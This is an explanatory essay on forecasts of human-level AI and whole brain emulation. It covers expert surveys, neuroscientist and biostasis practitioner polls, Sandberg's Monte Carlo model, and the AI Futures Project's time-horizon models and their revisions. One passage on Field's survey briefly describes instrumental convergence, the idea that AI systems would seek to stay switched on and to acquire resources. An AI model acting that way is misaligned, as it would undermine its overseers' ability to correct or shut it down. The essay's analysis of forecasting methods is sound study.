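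The three scenarios also had to cover every possible future, so votes for "slow" could include panelists who expected even less progress than that scenario describes. The Institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The corrected result still does not give a probability of rapid progress.

The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show how individuals change their minds, which the 49 matched answers from 2019 could not. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the question about AI's importance twice. The level they expected moved by one step or less for 74% of them, rose by more than one step for 15%, and fell by more than one step for 11%. One step is the distance from electricity to agriculture, so about a quarter of the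 panelists changed their minds a great deal in nine months. Most of these changes cancelled out, and the experts' average rose by only 0.2 of a step. Some panelists may have been reacting to progress that was faster than the panel had expected, as on a hard programming test described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

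### Disagreement behind the numbers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for a 2025 report. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This looks like a rare case of agreement, and it concerns the question that Sarma and colleagues consider central.

Those respondents agree about what won't work, but they may disagree about what will. One might believe that AI needs explicit logical reasoning, and another that it needs a body. Doubt about scaling doesn't imply a late date for AGI either, since a researcher may expect somebody to find the missing idea within five years. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes, because a technique that was new in 2023 could be standard by 2025. A supporter of scaling and a sceptic might have disagreed about whether the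 same system was an example of scaling.

Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to try to explain why they disagree about how dangerous AI is. The answers fell into two clusters, with some experts seeing AI as a tool that people can control and others as an agent that people may be unable to control. The two groups differed on how important safety research is, but 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

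Field also asked whether the experts knew some ideas from AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps the arguments are persuasive and most researchers haven't encountered them, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the dangers of AI. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. A researcher could learn more by explaining the argument to a random half of a sample and then comparing how concerned the two halves are.

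Experts also disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. The 2023 respondents read an argument that this would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Their median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was only 10% two years after HLMI, and 60% after thirty years. Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, and those at leading companies were most worried about automating their own job.

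Researchers' opinions on what to do about AI are easily misread as forecasts. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had asked respondents what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. These results don't establish a trend, because people may not support the pace that would make them most optimistic. Support for a slowdown also doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks disaster is, since one may want it because disaster seems likely and another because even a 1% chance is too high.

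### What an average of such answers can mean

Averages of many rough guesses are sometimes accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Grace and colleagues mention this in defence of their combined forecasts. It works well only when the errors are largely independent. Suppose that each forecaster's date is typically wrong by *σ* years, and that the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*. The typical error of an average of *n* forecasters is then

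*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If *σ* is 20 years and the errors are independent, an average over 1,714 people will typically be wrong by about six months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average will typically be wrong by about ten years, and a survey of 100 people would be almost as accurate. Nobody knows the correlation for AGI dates, but it is unlikely to be zero among people who read the same papers and saw ChatGPT launch in the same month. A question that pushes everyone's answer in the same direction also adds an error, which more respondents would not remove.

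A larger survey measures researchers' average opinion more precisely. The published margin of error was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 for this reason, and Grace and colleagues warn readers not to take the narrower margin as a sign that opinions had converged. Respondents still disagreed widely. In Adamczewski's analysis, which combines the questions about tasks and jobs, a quarter of respondents gave automation less than a 1% chance of happening by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

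Estimates of the probability of full automation of labour by 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Many respondents were close to certain, in opposite directions, so the average of a little below 50% could easily be mistaken for widespread uncertainty. Adamczewski recommends that anyone reporting the survey show this spread and give a range of years instead of a single date.

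The surveys are more reliable as evidence about the researchers themselves. Grace argues that thousands of answers have disproved the old assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether 5% is the right number. Repeating a question in the same words can also reveal a change of opinion, like the one in 2023, but it can't show whether the new opinion is closer to the truth.

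The 2023 survey yields several dates for human-level AI, depending on which answers are used. The date is 2040 among respondents who named years, 2057 among those who gave probabilities, and 2047 for both groups together. It is 2116 when the question is about jobs, and 2073 in Adamczewski's combination of tasks and jobs. Each date is a fair summary of some of the answers, but the survey contains no evidence about which is closest to the year when human-level AI will arrive.

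## Surveys on brain emulation and on which route comes first

There are far fewer surveys on brain emulation than on AGI, and the main recent one approaches it through memory. A copy of a particular brain has to remember what the original remembered, so researchers must first know where the brain stores memories and how to copy them. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists about this between August and October 2024.

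The organisers invited 273 researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 33 replied (12.1%). They also invited 3,830 people from the abstract booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 replied (7.3%). Both response rates were below the 15% of the 2023 AI survey, even though the engram specialists received $75 each and the others $20. The organisers kept the invitation general, as those of the AI survey had, and mentioned only the neuroscience of memory.

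### Where the brain keeps a memory

In 2016 a group of engram researchers wrote that there was "a clear consensus" that the brain stores memories in particular groups of synapses, the connections between neurons. The survey partly supports them, since 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in these connections and their strengths, and not of molecular details.

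Fewer respondents agreed on what this implies. They were asked whether anyone could in principle read a specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a complete snapshot of an animal's brain, down to the states of individual biomolecules. Only 45.6% thought so, and 32.1% disagreed.

A researcher can consistently believe that synapses store memories and that a snapshot of them would be unreadable, because reading it would also require knowing how synapses encode memories. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% of respondents chose recordings of the brain's changing activity and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the problem to genetics, where biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein. Neuroscientists have not agreed on an equivalent rule for memory.

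They haven't agreed on its scale either. Most respondents thought a scan could ignore the atomic details of biomolecules, and most thought it must capture structures about 500 nanometres across. No single feature between those limits stood out as the one that matters. A typical protein is roughly 5 nanometres across, and a scan at that resolution must record about a million times as many points as a scan at 500 nanometres. If scanning capacity doubled every two years, a millionfold increase would take about forty years, so the choice of scale alone could move a date for emulation by decades.

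### Two clusters of answers

The survey then asked respondents for probabilities about an animal's brain preserved by fixing its structure with chemicals and then storing it at a very low temperature. They were to assume that the procedure had worked ideally.

| What might be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
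| Making an emulation with the animal's memories, using activity recordings from other members of its species | 40% |
| Making such an emulation, using recordings from the animal's own brain cells | 62% |

The first two medians are almost the same, even though reproducing all of an animal's memory should be much harder than decoding a few memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues included the emulation question as the more demanding test. The recordings from other animals may have offset some of the extra difficulty, or respondents may have answered both questions from a general feeling about preserved brains.

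The neuroscientists' answers clustered near 10% and near 75%, so the 41% describes their views poorly, just as the average did for AI researchers' estimates of full automation by 2100. A statistical test indicated that chance was unlikely to produce two such peaks.

As in the 2011 conference poll, specialists' answers did not clearly differ from other respondents'. The decoding estimate had correlations of −0.08 with self-rated expertise in memory, −0.01 with expertise in brain preservation and 0.14 with expertise in modelling neurons, none reliably different from zero. The engram specialists gave a lower median than the conference group, 30% against 50%. This gap would be important if real, since they study memory traces most closely, but there were so few of them that chance could explain it. Respondents' other beliefs predicted their estimates much better. For instance, those who thought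 decoding likely also tended to think emulation likely, with a correlation of 0.52.

Each person also guessed what the other participants would say about decoding. The correlation between people's own estimates and these guesses was 0.76, higher than for any other answer. Some correlation is expected, since someone who knows nothing about colleagues' opinions can reasonably treat their own as a clue. However, neuroscientists who knew that the field was divided would guess roughly the same median whichever side they were on. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues infer that participants don't necessarily appreciate how widely opinions differ. A government adviser who consulted one neuroscientist from either cluster could easily be given that person's opinion as the opinion of the field.

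### Dates for a worm, a mouse and a person

Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each of three species. These are the medians:

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The worm has 302 neurons, a mouse about 70 million and a person about 86 billion. Going from worm to mouse takes about 18 doublings in the number of neurons, and going from mouse to human only about 10, but the median dates are 20 years apart for the first step and 60 for the second. If the number of neurons that researchers can emulate doubled at a steady rate, the first step would take longer. Respondents may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as that researchers can't open a healthy person's skull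 to record from the brain as they can a mouse's. The published analysis doesn't cover the hundreds of written comments in which respondents might have explained this.

The 90% dates are harder to reconcile with the other answers. Anyone who is 90% confident that a human emulation will exist by 2200 should be at least 90% confident that one is possible. Yet the median estimate of the chance that an emulation could work even in theory, with a full map and recordings from the same animal, was 62%. The two medians could come from different people, with sceptics answering "never" and the rest naming a year. Being asked for a year may also have led people to assume success, as it may have in the surveys of AI researchers.

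The date for human brain emulation is also less precise than it looks, because respondents chose from a list that rose in ten-year steps to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200.

Others who have thought about emulation give very different answers. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes for readers of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought the necessary technologies were attainable by very roughly the middle of this century. The notes also mention the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that emulation is infeasible because it would have to simulate individual molecules. Bostrom and Jones disagree mostly about how much detail a copy needs, and the neuroscientists also failed to agree on this.

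The worm forecast will be the first that can be checked, so it could start to give these forecasters a track record. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the worm's wiring already reproduce some of its behaviours, and that models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known activity of certain circuits. One fly model partly reproduced the insect's feeding behaviour, and Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues think this may have encouraged their respondents. But feeding is largely instinctive, so this result doesn't show that a map of a brain contains what an individual fly has learned.

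The worm forecast may be difficult to score, even in 2045, unless researchers agree on what counts as an emulation. The survey required an emulation to behave indistinguishably from the original animal, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues set out minimum conditions that a model could meet without being accurate. They also complain that the field has no standard criteria for judging emulations.

### People closer to the work

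Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and probably few of the 312 respondents are among them. Zanichelli and colleagues put the total at under 5,000 even when they include overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. They write that one person joining or leaving a field this small can change its course. Forecasting emulation therefore partly means forecasting who will join the field and who will fund it.

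Brain mapping depends heavily on funding. Mapping the worm's brain originally cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on larval zebrafish has cut this to about $100, largely because AI now does much of the tracing. At that rate, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion to map and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are larger and more intricate, so the real figures would be higher at today's prices.

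No survey has polled those 500 people as a group. The nearest substitute is a survey of people in biostasis, a neighbouring field with a large stake in the answer. Biostasis is the long-term preservation of people, usually just after legal death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 people who work in the field to give their views between April and June 2025, and 22 did. McKenzie and Kendziorra, who both worked on the neuroscientist survey, also took part in this project.

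The practitioners estimated the probability that each of three technologies would ever be able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier. Their average estimates were 62% for emulation, 53% for molecular nanotechnology (machines that could rebuild tissue molecule by molecule), and 23% for more conventional cell repair. Fourteen of the 22 expected emulation to become available first.

The neuroscientists' median for making an emulation from a preserved brain, without recordings from the same animal, was 40%. The practitioners' estimate was higher, at 62%, even though they were asked about real patients, many of whom reached the preservation team late, while the neuroscientists assumed a perfect procedure. But the practitioners' question required only one well-preserved patient. They were also told to assume that technology had advanced as far as it needed to and that the organisations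 storing the bodies had survived, so the 62% is not the chance that anybody will be revived.

Selection probably explains much of the difference, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. Optimists are more likely to join the field, as with AGI research, and 59% of the respondents had been in it for at least ten years. Their view of memory was less unusual. The questionnaire reused the statement that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and their strengths, and 17 of 21 practitioners (81%) agreed, compared with 70.5% of the neuroscientists. With so few people, chance could easily account for the gap. So the practitioners seem to start from much the same neuroscience and draw a more hopeful conclusion from it.

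They, too, disagree about how detailed a scan must be. McKenzie and colleagues think the level of detail required will affect how soon emulation arrives but probably not whether it does, since better instruments could eventually record every molecule. Their argument holds if the preserved brain still contains the necessary information. If memories depend partly on something that preservation destroys, such as the electrical activity that 46.5% of the neuroscientists wanted to record, no scan of the preserved brain will recover them.

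### Early workshops on emulation and AGI

Since at least 2009, people worried about AI have wanted to know whether brain emulation will arrive before AGI, because they think the order could affect how dangerous AGI is. Sandberg, who later built a computer simulation to estimate when emulation will arrive, reported that a 2009 workshop reached no useful consensus.

There was more agreement about safety. In an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI, according to *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011). Salamon gives one reason in a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. If a project is four years ahead of its rivals when it emulates its researchers, and the emulations run a thousand times faster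 than a human brain, they have 4,000 years of working time to design a safe AGI before anyone catches up.

Salamon was much less sure that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs faster hardware, better brain imaging and a better theory of how neurons compute, and progress in all three also helps people who want to build neuromorphic AI. Such an AI might lack human values and have a design that no one fully understands.

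At a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit, participants estimated the chance of a good outcome for each route. In their report, Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser gave an estimate of roughly 14% if de novo AI comes first, and argued that neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before a full emulation. The group's best guess was that people should not speed up emulation research, mainly because this would, if anything, bring superhuman AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. Salamon and Muehlhauser admitted that their elicitation had many design flaws. Some readers found 14% far too optimistic and wondered whether it included partial successes.

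The 2009 poll and the 2011 advice can be consistent, because a safer route can still be a bad one to promote. The workshop put the chance of a good outcome at 14% if de novo AI comes first. Suppose the chance is 30% if emulation comes first and 10% if neuromorphic AI does, and that extra money for brain research lowers the probability that de novo AI comes first by ten percentage points. If three of those points go to emulation and seven to neuromorphic AI, the overall chance of a good outcome rises by 0.2 points. If one goes to emulation and nine to neuromorphic AI, it falls by 0.2 points. People could therefore agree on how safe each route is and still give opposite advice, because they disagree about how much the money would help each technology.

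The idea returned when expected dates for AGI moved closer. In May 2023 Sandberg and Allison Duettmann chaired a meeting in Oxford, recorded in *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (Foresight Institute, 2023). The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on new technologies, explained that some people now wondered whether a concerted effort could finish emulation before AGI. This would work only if AGI were not extremely close and if money could speed up emulation considerably. There was little evidence on the second condition. An article from the Foresight Institute describes the lack of consensus on the best path to emulation as a central difficulty and adds that the cost and duration of each path are uncertain.

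### Which kind of digital mind comes first

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked a related question of 67 people in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical person. The participants included 18 specialists in digital minds, 18 in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. These are the median answers about which systems could have experiences at all, and which would be the first digital mind:

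| Type of system | Could in principle have experiences | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, such as a language model | 70% | 50% |
| Brain simulation, including emulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum systems | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | | 20% |

Participants thought brain simulations were the type of digital mind most likely to be capable of experience, but that machine learning was more likely to come first. Excluding the possibility that no digital mind will ever exist, their average answers imply about a 61% chance that machine learning comes first and a 23% chance that brain simulation does.

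The question is about the first digital mind, which may not be the first AGI. A machine learning system could reach AGI without having any experiences, and a brain emulation might then still be the first digital mind. This makes the low figure for brain simulation more striking, because participants were judging it on the capacity for experience, where they thought it had the advantage.

Their written reasons concerned investment more than the nature of consciousness. Machine learning systems already exist, and companies spend heavily on improving them, while large brain projects have disappointed. One participant said a branch of the Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, had "ultimately failed to deliver" on its goals. Caviola and Saad also report the view that money that might once have funded such projects will now go to AI, where it can earn a profit.

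Opinion seems to have moved. In the 2011 conference poll by Sandberg and Bostrom, respondents split fairly evenly between emulation, biologically inspired designs and wholly artificial ones. But the two surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them can't show how many people changed their minds. One participant in 2025 recalled that before large language models, people expected digital minds before AGI, and that they now expect the reverse. The same person doubted that the reversal was justified, since AI may have acquired signs of consciousness so gradually that nobody kept track, and people may keep deciding that consciousness requires whatever AI still lacks.

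Relying on investment gives these forecasters a shared basis, since anyone can see where the money goes. It is a better basis than the neuroscientists had for judging preserved brains. But spending is evidence of what investors expect, and it can change quickly. For example, a cheap way to map a mouse brain would probably attract new investment.

The participants also had trouble predicting each other's estimates. Each estimated the chance of a digital mind by 2040 and then guessed the median estimate in their own professional group.

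| Group | Average guess at the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 42% | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy | 32% | 50% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 33% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 30% | 15% |

The guesses all fall between 30% and 42%, while the true medians range from 15% to 50.5%. Members of each group apparently expected their colleagues to hold moderate views, and only the philosophers and other academics were about right. Seven forecasters are too few to support firm conclusions, but their low median deserves some attention because they specialise in estimating probabilities. People who study digital minds, by contrast, have more reason than most to think them likely. Caviola and Saad warn that their whole sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously.

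Separate surveys of the two fields suggest that AGI will arrive before human brain emulation. The neuroscientists' median forecast gives a human emulation a 10% chance by 2075, while the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives AGI about a 60% chance by 2065. However, neither survey asked respondents to consider the other technology, and AGI would surely affect the date of emulation. AI has already made brain mapping far cheaper. A neuroscientist who expected AGI in 2065 and a human emulation in 2125 would have to believe that emulation would still take sixty years with help from machines as capable as any scientist. The 2125 date makes more sense as the forecast of someone who expects AGI much later or didn't think about it.

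Participants in the digital minds survey did consider AGI and brain emulation together, and several expected AI to speed up emulation. That help would come too late for emulation to arrive before AGI. At least one participant suggested in a written answer that emulation could come first only if developers agreed to stop building AGI with machine learning.

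## Forecasting models and the guesses inside them

A survey records the date a researcher expects, but not the reasoning behind it. Someone who builds a forecasting model has to write down each step of that reasoning, put a number on it and say how the steps fit together. If researchers in a field accepted the same model and the same numbers, they would have a shared basis for their estimates. Such models now exist for both brain emulation and AGI.

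### Sandberg's simulation of brain emulation

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for brain emulation. Sarma and colleagues summarise its requirements as a scanner that can image a brain finely enough, a way to turn the scan into a working model, and a computer that can run it. The roadmap also listed levels of detail at which people might copy a brain, down to individual molecules, and estimated the computing power needed for each.

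Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, built a simulation on these levels. It draws its inputs at random, works out when emulation would arrive, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each run has five steps:

1. Draw a level of detail, usually close to a detailed electrical model of every neuron, which a workshop had agreed was the likeliest requirement. The level determines how much computing power an emulation needs.
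2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a future path for computing power per dollar, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data. The hardware is ready once the budget buys enough power.
4. Draw a year in the next thirty when large-scale scanning research begins, and then a time for it to succeed, typically about ten years, as with the mapping of the human genome.
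5. Draw a time for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. It starts from the same year but varies far more, with a standard deviation of thirty years.

Emulation needs all three components, so it arrives with the last of them:

arrival = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

This rule makes the predicted date later than it would be for any single component. If the three components were independent and each had an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three were ready by then would be only one in eight.

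In the simulation runs where emulation arrives, the median arrival date is 2064, and the middle half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. But in 20% of all runs it never arrives, because computing power levels off too soon. With those runs included, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s. Sarma and colleagues give 2064 as the date for a 50% chance without saying that this excludes the runs where emulation never arrives. They also attribute the date to the 2008 roadmap, but it comes from the simulation six years later.

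### One input, three answers

Sandberg also ran the simulation with a second set of computing data, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and with a curve that never levels off.

| Computing trend | Runs that never succeed | Median date among successes | Chance by that date, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main dataset | 20% | 2064 | 40% |
| S-shaped curve, Nordhaus's data | 51% | 2059 | About 25% |
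| Exponential curve with no ceiling | None | 2115 | 50% |

Nordhaus's data makes early success more likely and eventual success much less likely than in the main version, a difference that the first two medians don't show. Counting failures, it gives emulation about a 5% chance by 2040, compared with 2% in the main version. By 2074 it gives only 37%, a level the main version had already passed by 2064.

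Robin Hanson objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias, to the levelling off in an earlier version of the paper, which used Nordhaus's data. An S-shaped curve implies that the cost of computing soon stops falling for good, so growing a brain from proteins would always be cheaper than emulating one in a machine. Hanson called this "crazy implausible", because biology seems far from the cheapest possible way to compute. He added that a fixed range of budgets implies an end to economic growth.

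Budget growth makes little difference to the median, because at 3% a year budgets would rise about fourfold in fifty years, and the simulation's range already covers a factor of a thousand. Over several centuries, though, growth would turn many of the failures into late successes, so Hanson has a good case against "never" but a weaker one for an earlier date. The exponential version removes the floor and therefore all the failures, but its median is half a century later because it follows the slow long-run trend in computing instead of the faster recent one.

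Computing power is also the best-documented input, but good records of the past evidently don't narrow forecasts of the distant future much. The main version's 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 spans about 37 powers of ten.

The neuroscience input has no such records. Sandberg writes that for interpreting scans, the reference class "will become apparent too late to be useful", because researchers will know which past projects the problem resembles only after they have solved much of it. He thinks scanning, by contrast, can be compared with other efforts to scale up a measuring technique. He also assumes that the interpretation problem has a solution, but says nobody can estimate the probability that it does.

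The simulation may still underestimate the difficulty of scanning, because it leaves out the cost. Mapping a human brain at the zebrafish rate would cost $8.6 trillion, more than 8,000 times the largest computing budget in any run. Scanning is the last component to arrive in only 8% of the main version's runs, compared with 56% for hardware and 35% for neuroscience, but including a realistic price would probably increase scanning's share.

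The order in which the prerequisites arrive affects the consequences of emulation as well as its date. If hardware comes last, researchers will probably have emulated smaller animals first, so the world will have some warning, and the first human emulations will be expensive. If neuroscience comes last, success could be sudden, and there could be so much spare computing power that $1 million might pay for billions of emulations. Two people who accept Sandberg's median but disagree about the slowest step should therefore expect very different consequences.

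Sandberg advises readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the simulation mostly combines "the author's own guesses". Readers can use it to replace those guesses with their own and see what changes.

### From the brain to the time horizon

Early AGI models also started from the brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, predicted human-level AI for roughly the time when computers would match the brain's processing speed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy instead estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system. Her report used several "biological anchors", including the computation a brain performs over a lifetime and the computation evolution needed to produce the brain. She compared these with forecasts of the computing power developers could afford, and her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

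Two years later Cotra moved her median to about 2040 because algorithms and computing power had improved faster than she expected. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this type produce estimates of around 2030 when updated with newer trend data. They also note that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and that nobody has shown that matching it would be enough for AGI.

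AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases its forecasts on measurements of AI systems rather than on the brain. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

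The model's main evidence is the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert an hour. Sarma and colleagues report that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If such a trend continues at a steady rate, then

time to milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

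Suppose the present 80% horizon is one hour, an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three working years (about 6,000 hours), and each doubling takes 5.5 months. The horizon must double between twelve and thirteen times, which takes nearly six years. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of only one working year and each doubling takes four months, reaching it takes under four years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, changed both inputs in this way in early 2026, as *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains. He shortened the doubling time based on new measurements, and lowered the required horizon because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In the example, the doubling time accounts for about three-quarters of the change, so most of it comes from data. But the required horizon could be wrong by much more than a factor of three. Kokotajlo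 had earlier wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether one of 100 years would be needed. Those two values are ten doublings apart, or more than three years at four months per doubling.

The full model then adjusts the trend. Growth in computing power and research staff may slow, which would delay the milestone, while AI that helps with AI research would bring it forward. The authors also expect each doubling to come faster than the last. They argue that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of any length would have an unlimited horizon, so the curve must eventually shoot upwards. When Kokotajlo switched to steady doublings and kept his other inputs the same, his date moved five years later, to 2034.

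The AI Futures Project says only some of its model's inputs rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". The authors then use their judgement to adjust the output. For example, the model gave late 2030 with Eli Lifland's inputs, but his own median was mid 2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

### A critic and a five-year correction

Lifland had reason to expect mistakes. In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of an earlier version of the forecasting model, which was used for *AI 2027* and also relied on time horizons. One of titotal's main objections was to the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last.

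A little arithmetic shows why that assumption matters so much. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total can never exceed

5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

however many doublings are needed. Starting from a one-hour horizon, an AI would reach 6,000 hours in about 37 months. Starting from one second, it would take about 46. A present ability 3,600 times lower would delay the forecast by less than ten months, whereas with steady five-month doublings it would add five years. So with this curve, the forecast depends heavily on its assumed shape and only weakly on how capable AI is today.

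In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project thanks titotal for finding a few mistakes but rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the model was "bad". Its own corrections soon proved larger than that reply might suggest. With median inputs and ever-faster doublings, the old model put its milestone, a somewhat stronger AI programmer, in January 2027, while the December 2025 model put it in December 2031.

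About two of those five years came from changes to the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The old model had ignored that improvements get harder to find, and it contained a programming error. Expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added another year. Including the computing power that experiments use, which the old model had left out, also added a year. Revised inputs, mostly about time horizons, added the last year. The authors say that these improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

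By August 2026 they had moved further towards titotal's position. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about whether the horizon will start doubling faster.

### How the authors' dates moved

The authors have revised their dates in both directions. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that Kokotajlo had moved to a later date before it came out. These are the medians since the new model:

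| Date of update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid 2032 | Corrections to the old model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate of the pace of progress |

The August update moved the dates only slightly, but it added two other ways to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20. He also estimated that the gain from AI (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about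 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three methods gave nearly the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement should probably count for less than agreement between three independent forecasters, because he chose the inputs to all three methods. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

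They also have a method that doesn't need a time horizon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Stretching the scenario's timeline to match that pace gives another date, but this assumes the rest of the scenario will unfold as written, only more slowly.

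The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group.

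All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder, so the change is bigger than it looks in the table. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

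To obtain new forecasts, Lifland and colleagues discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining runs gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid 2028. Discarding runs is a standard way to update a model, but it works best when the observation was reasonably likely under the model. METR's estimate was unlikely enough to suggest that something in the model is wrong, and the remaining runs may share the fault. The researchers looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

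Kokotajlo and Lifland had used the same model for almost a year, but their forecasts stayed two to three years apart because they chose different inputs. New evidence then brought their forecasts together, but that evidence also depends partly on judgement. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, so that a doubling overall implies a factor of 1.7 from AI, then AI's contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4.

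### Kokotajlo, Erdil and the feedback loop

Critics can reject specific assumptions in both models. Hanson rejected the floor under computing costs, and titotal rejected the accelerating curve. In a survey, each would simply have given a different date. But users still have to supply the models' inputs, and specialists dispute some of them. Neuroscientists don't agree on how much detail a copied brain needs, and Kokotajlo could not say within a factor of a thousand what time horizon an AI would need to replace a programmer.

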